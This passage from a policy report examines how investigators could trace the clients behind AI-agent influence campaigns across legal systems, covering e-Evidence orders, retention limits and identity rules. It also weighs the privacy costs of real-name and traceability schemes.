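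Meta and X both normally tell users about a request for their data before handing it over. An operator who was notified could wipe the machines that ran the agents, so police would first want an order forbidding the company to notify the operator.

Both platforms also require police to name the account, and police who have only a comment could not do that at a model provider. A US court may allow police to start with a prompt and ask for the account instead, since a warrant has already made OpenAI search for a user this way. Anti-Corruption Report still describes the law on access to AI records as unsettled. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a 2026 study of consumer privacy, finds that the law treats a chatbot conversation as an ordinary record, and that users depend mainly on the provider's retention choices to protect it.

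Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid US order must produce the data it controls, even if that data is stored abroad. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU is still negotiating one, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*. Without an agreement, the Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the content of communications to foreign authorities.

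Those authorities have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. HaystackID cites a European Commission comparison that puts the average wait at ten months.

### Direct orders within the EU

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge or prosecutor in one member state send an order for data directly to a company's representative in another. The company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for not complying. A separate preservation order freezes data for 60 days, with one extension of 30 days. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

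An emergency requires an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure, so a campaign of false comments would rarely count as one. A campaign in which agents urged people to attack a journalist at home might qualify.

The data prosecutors can obtain depends on the crime they are investigating. In any criminal investigation, they can request data that identifies a user. To obtain prompts or private messages, they need a judge's approval, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Attacks on information systems are exempt from the three-year rule. A prosecutor might therefore be able to read the firm's prompts if the firm had hacked real voters' accounts, but not if its only crime was a minor libel.

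EUR-Lex's official summary, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, lists two further limits that matter for finding sponsors. The orders are available only in criminal proceedings, so an election regulator cannot use them in its own inquiries. They also do not cover banks or payment services, so investigators need a slower route to get records of the client's payment to the marketing firm.

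How far the regulation covers AI companies is uncertain. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another, such as Facebook. It also covers services that store or process users' data, if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot that saves conversations, or a service that hosts agents and their files, seems likely to meet that test. An interface that answers a request and deletes it 30 days later is a harder case, and a court may have to decide it.

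The EU's e-Evidence Regulation cannot recover data that a company has already deleted. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that the regulation covers only evidence stored when an order arrives. European courts have restricted laws that would make companies keep everyone's data in case police need it.

Many governments were also late in adopting the national laws that accompany the regulation. HaystackID reports that only 11 of the EU's 27 states had done so by 24 July, and Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states on the day the regulation took effect.

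### One request, from election day to the client

Suppose the 600 accounts target an election in an EU country. The marketing firm and its bank are outside the EU, and the model provider is American. The agents stop on election day (day 0). A few of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins the firm had stolen, and that offence allows prosecutors to request content.

| Day | Step | What determines the time |
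|---|---|---|
| 5 | A prosecutor orders Meta's Irish company to identify the users of the accounts | Time to open the case |
| 15 | Meta supplies login addresses, which belong to a hosting company in another EU country | Ten-day limit |
| 17 | The prosecutor orders the hosting company to identify its customer | Drafting |
| 27 | The hosting company names the marketing firm | Ten-day limit |
| 28 | A watermark has shown which company's model wrote the comments, so the authorities order that company to freeze the firm's account | Drafting |
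| 30 | The authorities ask the firm's country for its bank records | Drafting |
| 31 | A judge orders the model provider to produce the frozen prompts | Judicial approval |
| 41 | The provider objects that US law forbids it to disclose them | Ten-day limit for objections |
| 45 | The authorities ask the US government for the prompts | Drafting |
| About 335 | The bank records arrive and may name the client | Ten-month average |
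| About 350 | The prompts arrive | Ten-month average |

The drafting times are invented, and companies can answer before the deadline. The table also assumes that every country cooperates and that every company's local representative is ready to receive orders.

Most of the prompts disappear in the first four weeks. The freeze on day 28 saves only what the provider received in the previous 30 days, which covers just the last two days of the campaign. A freeze three days later would save none of the campaign's prompts. An order on day 5 could save 25 days of them, but the prosecutor does not know by then which customer's account to freeze. The provider might keep flagged prompts longer, but safety software is unlikely to flag a request for a polite comment about a candidate.

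The later delay does less damage to the prompts, because the request to the US government on day 45 keeps the freeze in place past day 88, when it would normally end. The provider's objection also suspends the order until a court in the prosecutor's country reviews the conflict between the two laws. The winner of the election could have been in office for most of a year by the time anyone learns the client's name.

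### Access for researchers

Academics can ask for some platform data without a criminal case. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers access to data that the largest platforms and search engines do not publish. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Researchers apply to a national regulator. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describes a simpler route to data that is already public. To use it, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect personal data.

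Vetted access is meant for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, not for identifying suspects. It could still help link accounts run by agents that vary what they post. Researchers might ask for login and device records with the real values replaced by codes, then check whether accounts that have nothing in common in public have a code in common. They would learn that the accounts were linked but not who owned them, and could tell the platform or the police where to look.

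Researchers' access to X's data has been slow to arrive. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for providing it and gave the company six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

From January 2027 the rules will also apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's web search and that it is still unsettled whether the rules will fully cover the chat function. Agents mostly use OpenAI's programming interface, which resembles a search engine even less than the chat function does. The designation is therefore unlikely to give researchers the prompts behind a network of fake accounts.

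### Checking who the customer is

A frozen account is more useful if the company checked its owner's identity when it was opened. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers. Slack, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of infrastructure covered proxy services and domain name services. The rule could have affected operators like the Iranian network that posed as Americans and connected through US hosting companies and proxies.

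The proposal has not become law. In 2026, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

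Even if the rule had passed, a foreign firm could have rented servers through an American front company. The rule also concerned infrastructure, so it might not have applied to a customer who only sends requests to someone else's model. Model providers tend to focus their own checks on other dangers. Anthropic, for example, restricts its Mythos models to approved partners, and Google Cloud describes a verification programme for customers who use Claude in cybersecurity. Someone using a model to write comments about a candidate would need neither Mythos nor the cybersecurity programme.

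### Sharing between companies

Companies can warn each other much faster than governments can exchange evidence. OpenAI's tips helped Meta find the Burke Institute's accounts and helped Anthropic find the Kenyan user. US law generally lets a provider give another company a customer's non-content records, such as login addresses, but the provider needs legal process or a specific exception to give them to the government. European privacy law is stricter about sharing personal data with anyone.

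In the example above, Meta might have noticed the network a week before the election and sent the model provider a few dozen comments with their exact times. The provider could have searched while it still had more than three weeks of the campaign's prompts. Anthropic's policy allows it to keep data beyond 30 days to enforce its rules, so the evidence could still have existed when the prosecutor's order arrived.

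Google Cloud requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. This helps when a campaign buys access to a model through a cloud company, because otherwise the cloud company, which knows the customer, and the developer, which knows the model, might each see only part of the activity. But Anthropic says that when customers use its newest models through Amazon's Bedrock service, their data stays with Amazon, so a prosecutor who sends an order only to Anthropic may not get it.

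Under voluntary sharing, each company decides what is worth reporting, and a mistaken tip can put an innocent customer under suspicion in two places. Voluntary sharing is still the most promising way to save prompts, because they disappear so quickly.

### When three countries are involved

The law is weakest when the audience is outside the EU and the United States. Suppose the same campaign targets voters in Togo, one of the countries where Meta found the Israeli "Mother-Child" network. Togolese prosecutors cannot issue European orders, and they cannot use a request for legal assistance to have an EU prosecutor issue one for them, because the regulation excludes proceedings started to provide such assistance. Researchers cannot readily use Article 40, because harm to a Togolese election is not a systemic risk in the EU.

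That leaves mutual legal assistance. The government that receives a request may refuse it if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, and covert influence often is not. Governments can also refuse on procedural grounds, according to the UNODC teaching module *Data retention, preservation and access*. A Togolese prosecutor would need to make separate requests to the United States for the prompts and to the firm's home country for the contract and bank records. If the firm's home government commissioned the campaign, the prosecutor would be asking the sponsor for the contract and bank records.

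## What traceability costs in privacy

A vindictive government could identify its critics using the same records that a prosecutor might use to identify the client behind a covert campaign. Dissidents and covert operators take many of the same precautions, such as using VPNs, foreign phone numbers and invented names.

Platform rules against fake accounts can hurt the wrong people. On the day of Egypt's parliamentary election in November 2010, Facebook took down "We are all Khaled Said", a page with more than 400,000 followers, because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page was named after a man whom police had killed, and Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* recounts that it was being used to ask people to document fraud in the election. Facebook restored it after someone in the United States stood in as administrator.

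AI could make whistleblowers and journalists' sources easier to find. Suppose a hospital employee has a model rewrite a complaint so that managers won't recognise the style. If the provider watermarks each customer's text with a different key, it could trace the published complaint to the employee's account.

Ordinary people who use agents would also leave more records of what they do. One person might have an agent book a clinic appointment, compare divorce lawyers and write to a newspaper. If the agent's delegation credential names the user, the clinic, the lawyers and the newspaper all receive the same name and could combine their records.

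### Anonymous speech and accountability

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is a classic legal defence of anonymous political speech. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, according to a summary by the FEC, the US campaign finance regulator. The US Supreme Court overturned the fine and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Ohio's law covered even truthful leaflets handed out by people acting alone, months before a vote on a ballot question. A narrower law against paid networks that lie about candidates might therefore survive a legal challenge.

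The Constitutional Court of Korea argued in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012) that anonymity lets people with little social or political influence criticise the majority and the state, and lets readers judge their opinions without knowing their class, age or gender. The court also expected many people who had to give their names to stay silent because they couldn't be sure which posts were illegal. That harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the comments people decided not to write.

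Justice Scalia, dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), noted that every state except California had some version of Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, and argued that people who have to sign a statement are less likely to lie in it. Defenders of agent identification add that a court cannot ask whether anyone acted wrongfully unless it can connect an agent to a person.

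Influence campaigns strengthen this argument because their accounts also mislead readers about how many people are speaking. McIntyre left her name off some leaflets but was still one voter, while the marketing firm in the invented campaign passes itself off as 600. Preventing that deception does not necessarily require anyone's name, and some of the designs discussed below are based on this idea.

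### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2007, South Korea began requiring its biggest websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. In 2009 it extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 daily users, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Users could still post under screen names, but the site or a verification company checked their real names, usually against national registration numbers.

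Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, measured the effect on two political forums. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule began, and did the same for the previous year.

| Forum | Before the rule | After the rule | Same periods a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users had screen names | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95%, then 6.68% |
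| Users already showed real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88%, then 5.17% |

On the forum with screen names, swearing fell by more than a quarter, although it had risen in the same months of 2006, which is reasonable evidence that the rule had some effect. Most of the overall fall came from frequent posters as a group, but after the rule, individual frequent posters who had sworn before became more likely to swear again. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in who was posting. Most large Korean sites already checked identities at registration before 2007, so the publicity around the rule may have mattered more than the check itself.

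Other studies had mixed results. Caragliano cites one in which two big portals kept deleting about 5% of posts as malicious, and others in which violent comments declined only briefly. The regulator's own research, which it submitted to the Constitutional Court, showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. None of this research measured covert campaigns, which can spread false claims in polite comments.

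A foreign campaign could easily have avoided the rule. When Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube, users got them back by changing their country setting. The regulator also exempted social networks, where many campaigns now operate. But foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post on many sites.

The real-name rule harmed privacy much more than lawmakers presumably intended. Sites had to keep a poster's identity data until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if it stayed up. In 2011 hackers stole the details of a reported 35 million people from SK Communications, and Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* concludes that the rule made the breach worse. Thieves could then use the stolen names and numbers to pass other sites' identity checks, so a rule meant to identify posters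 made it easier to post under someone else's name.

According to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), investigators also used the data to identify people who had written on several million web pages a year, without getting a warrant or telling those people. The author testified against the identity verification rule, so an official count would be better evidence.

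The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found that police could usually trace offenders through IP addresses and that sites could remove illegal posts. It also objected that the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers to make investigators' work easier.

*Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judged Korea's identity-verification rule a partial success that had kept public support, though younger and more progressive people tended to oppose it. In 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld a narrower version, which covered public institutions' message boards, by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

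### India's rule on tracing messages

India's 2021 IT Rules require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. The government defended the requirement as a tool for "very serious offenses", such as threats to national security, according to Tech Observer's *WhatsApp moves Delhi High Court to challenge new IT rules* (2021).

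WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. GALA's *An update on India's Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines* quotes a WhatsApp spokesperson objecting that traceability would require the service to keep "a fingerprint of every single message". Nobody knows in advance which message a court will ask about, so the service would have to keep fingerprints of everyone's messages to comply with an order about one.

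The first sender may also be the wrong person. If a voter copied a comment by one of the 600 accounts from Facebook into a WhatsApp group, the trace would end at the voter. Agents could evade a fingerprint based on exact text by wording each message differently, but people who forward a message unchanged would still be easy to trace.

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, and other companies later objected too. JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021) describes the early stages. Three years later the case was still going, and WhatsApp's lawyer told the judges that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes", according to Money9's *If told to break encryption, will pack up, WhatsApp warns govt*.

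### The EU Court and stored connection data

The EU's highest court has spent more than a decade deciding how much connection data governments can make companies store about everyone. In the Digital Rights Ireland case, it struck down an EU law that required such storage. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014) says the law interfered with privacy in a particularly serious way and went beyond what was strictly necessary.

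In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let governments require internet providers to store everyone's IP addresses, but only to fight serious crime, because a list of the sites someone visited can reveal a lot about them. It relaxed that limit in April 2024, in a case about a French agency that sends internet providers millions of automated requests a year to identify people who share copyrighted files.

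The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) allows officials to identify the person behind an IP address for minor offences if the provider keeps names, IP addresses and other connection data in separate stores that nobody can combine into a profile. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, compares the result to a black box in which an official enters an IP address and a time and gets back a name, but cannot browse the other data.

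La Quadrature du Net, the French group that lost the case, argues in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the court has authorised mass access to people's identities for petty purposes. The ruling does require approval from a court or independent body before officials link a repeat offender's name to the titles of the shared files, since the titles could reveal private interests.

That limit matters for political comments. An investigator who asks who used an address to attack Candidate A already knows what the person wrote, so learning the name reveals that person's politics. EDRi points out that this is true of most attempts to identify internet users, and reads the ruling as a reason to require a judge's approval in those cases. It also warns that police can avoid the judge by claiming that a request is not serious.

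The rules may loosen further. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, issued a non-binding opinion that proposed allowing general storage of all traffic and location data under similar conditions. According to the court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would still reject Belgium's current law, partly because it does not require companies to keep the types of data separate.

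### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can suspend a company's promise to delete data. In a 2025 copyright case, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would normally have erased, because the *New York Times* and other publishers thought the logs might contain evidence. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and most paid ChatGPT users, as well as API customers, but exempted enterprise and education services and customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

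The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed.

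The publishers then wanted to read some of the logs, and OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. In January 2026, a judge instead upheld an order for all 20 million, with personal details removed. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that a party who receives only search results may be unable to check whether they are complete. In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

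Removing names protects people less when part of a conversation is already public. If the hospital employee's chat were in the sample, a reader could recognise the published complaint and then read everything else the employee typed in that chat.

### Who gets checked

Even with an accurate detector, most identity checks can fall on the wrong people. Suppose agents run 10,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts, and the detector flags 95% of the agents' accounts and 0.1% of the others. It flags 9,500 accounts run by agents and 99,990 run by real people, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to agents.

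Now suppose the platform asks everyone it flags for an identity document. If 5% of the real people have no document or are afraid to show it, about 5,000 of them lose their accounts. If half of the agents' operators pass the check with bought or borrowed identities, the platform removes 4,750 agents, which is fewer than the number of real people it removes.

The platform could instead run a second test that needs no identity document, such as checking whether flagged accounts act together. The table assumes that this test keeps 90% of the agents on the list. The test also wrongly keeps 1% of the real people in the third row and 10% in the last row, where it repeats more of the detector's mistakes.

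| Who has to prove their identity | Real people | Agents | Real people per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,990,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Accounts the detector flags | 99,990 | 9,500 | 10.5 |
| Accounts that both tests flag | About 1,000 | 8,550 | 0.12 |
| Accounts that both tests flag, with more shared mistakes | About 10,000 | 8,550 | 1.2 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the third. Party volunteers who share the same articles every morning could fail both tests, and so could immigrants who write with the same translation tool. They would face repeated identity checks, and many would be politically active or belong to minorities.

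### Designs that limit the cost

Several designs reduce how much investigators or companies learn about people who have done nothing wrong. All of them require someone to behave well.

| Design | Who has to be trustworthy | How someone could abuse or extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential, which proves that a user is a real person without giving a name | The issuer, to give each person only one and not to track its use | A government could refuse credentials to its critics |
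| Openable pseudonym, which hides a name until a court or several parties unlock it | The people who hold the keys | Lawmakers could add minor offences to the list of reasons for unlocking |
| Search inside the company, which returns only matches | The company, to search fully and honestly | Police could search for a slogan and get a list of its supporters |
| Short retention | The company, to delete what it promised to delete | A court could suspend deletion for everyone |
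| Public audit of requests | The authorities, to record every request | Totals could hide the fact that most targets were journalists |

**Personhood credentials** let websites limit how many accounts each person opens. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then signs a secret number stored on the person's phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a signed number without revealing which one. It also combines the number with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The pseudonym is always the same on that site, so the site can limit each person to one account. Each site gets a different pseudonym, so sites can't use it to match their records about a person.

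The marketing firm would need 600 people's credentials to run 600 accounts. Renting them at $50 each would cost $30,000, which is expensive for a lone activist but not for a government. The credentials would not identify the firm, because their purpose is to limit fake crowds. Requiring them would also shut out people without the right documents, as South Korea's rule did, and a strict limit of one account per person could stop a dissident from keeping separate public and private accounts.

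**Openable pseudonyms** hide a user's name but let investigators recover it with a key. The user registers with a real identity, which the system encrypts, and websites see only the pseudonym. If one agency holds the key, the user's privacy depends entirely on that agency. A safer system splits the key between several holders.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The system picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points are enough to draw the line and find the 7, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders, they use a curve that takes three points to determine.

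If each of five holders has an independent 5% chance of giving in to an improper request, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.1%. But if one government can compel all five, splitting the key adds almost no protection. The holders should therefore be in different countries or answer to different institutions, though this would also slow lawful requests.

South Korea's rule was effectively a system of openable pseudonyms with weak safeguards. The public saw screen names, but investigators could get the real names without a judge's approval. The EU Court's rulings show that the permitted reasons for identifying people can expand. Police could at first use stored IP addresses only against serious crime, but can now use them against file sharing.

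Searches inside the company, such as a canary search, limit what investigators see, but the other side may not accept them, as the ChatGPT litigation shows. Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports that publishers have accused OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its data. OpenAI says the limits on sharing its logs protect users. Outsiders have no easy way to test the publishers' allegation.

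Investigators could make such searches easier to trust by planting known phrases in their own test accounts and checking whether the company finds them. A judge could also cap the number of matches, since two matching sessions may justify asking for names, but 300 would mostly belong to bystanders.

Deleting records soon after they are made protects people from misuse by a future government, employee or hacker, but it also destroys evidence. Under a 30-day limit, an operator only has to avoid attention for a month before the records of what they did are deleted.

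Public audits can reveal overuse of tracing that no single target would notice. The EU Court requires an independent body to review the French agency's system regularly, including how reliably it detects offences. An audit of campaign tracing should also publish how many of the people identified had no connection to a campaign. An audit would still miss any request that officials never recorded. Telling people afterwards that they had been identified would help, because they could then challenge the decision to identify them.

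### Always-on identification and tracing on request

Always-on identification gives investigators a name as soon as they find a suspicious account. It would also deter some careless domestic operators. But hostile operators can buy identities or use foreign services, and honest people cannot easily avoid the check. Enforcement is difficult even for an authoritarian government. When Beijing's real-name rule for microblogs took effect in March 2012, only about 19 million of Sina Weibo's 300 million users had registered their names, according to Caragliano.

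Requiring real names also doesn't stop people from behaving badly. Facebook has long required them, but Caragliano cites an independent survey in which almost 18% of US users reported negative experiences there, such as harassment, damaging rumours or data theft. The survey cannot show how much worse Facebook would have been without the policy.

Tracing on request is the better default for influence campaigns because it can start with a suspicious network and leave most people alone. Whether it leaves them alone depends on what companies must store beforehand. India's rule allows tracing only on request, but it would make WhatsApp record everyone's messages in advance. The EU Court's approach also starts with records about everyone, though it protects them more carefully.

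An agent that openly works for a business is a reasonable exception. It can carry a permanent identifier for the company without identifying the customers it talks to, and a company that is selling something has little claim to anonymity.

Tracing on request still fails if the company has already deleted the evidence. Keeping all records for longer would solve this but reduce every user's privacy. If the company instead preserved the marketing firm's records early, it could still delete everyone else's prompts on schedule.
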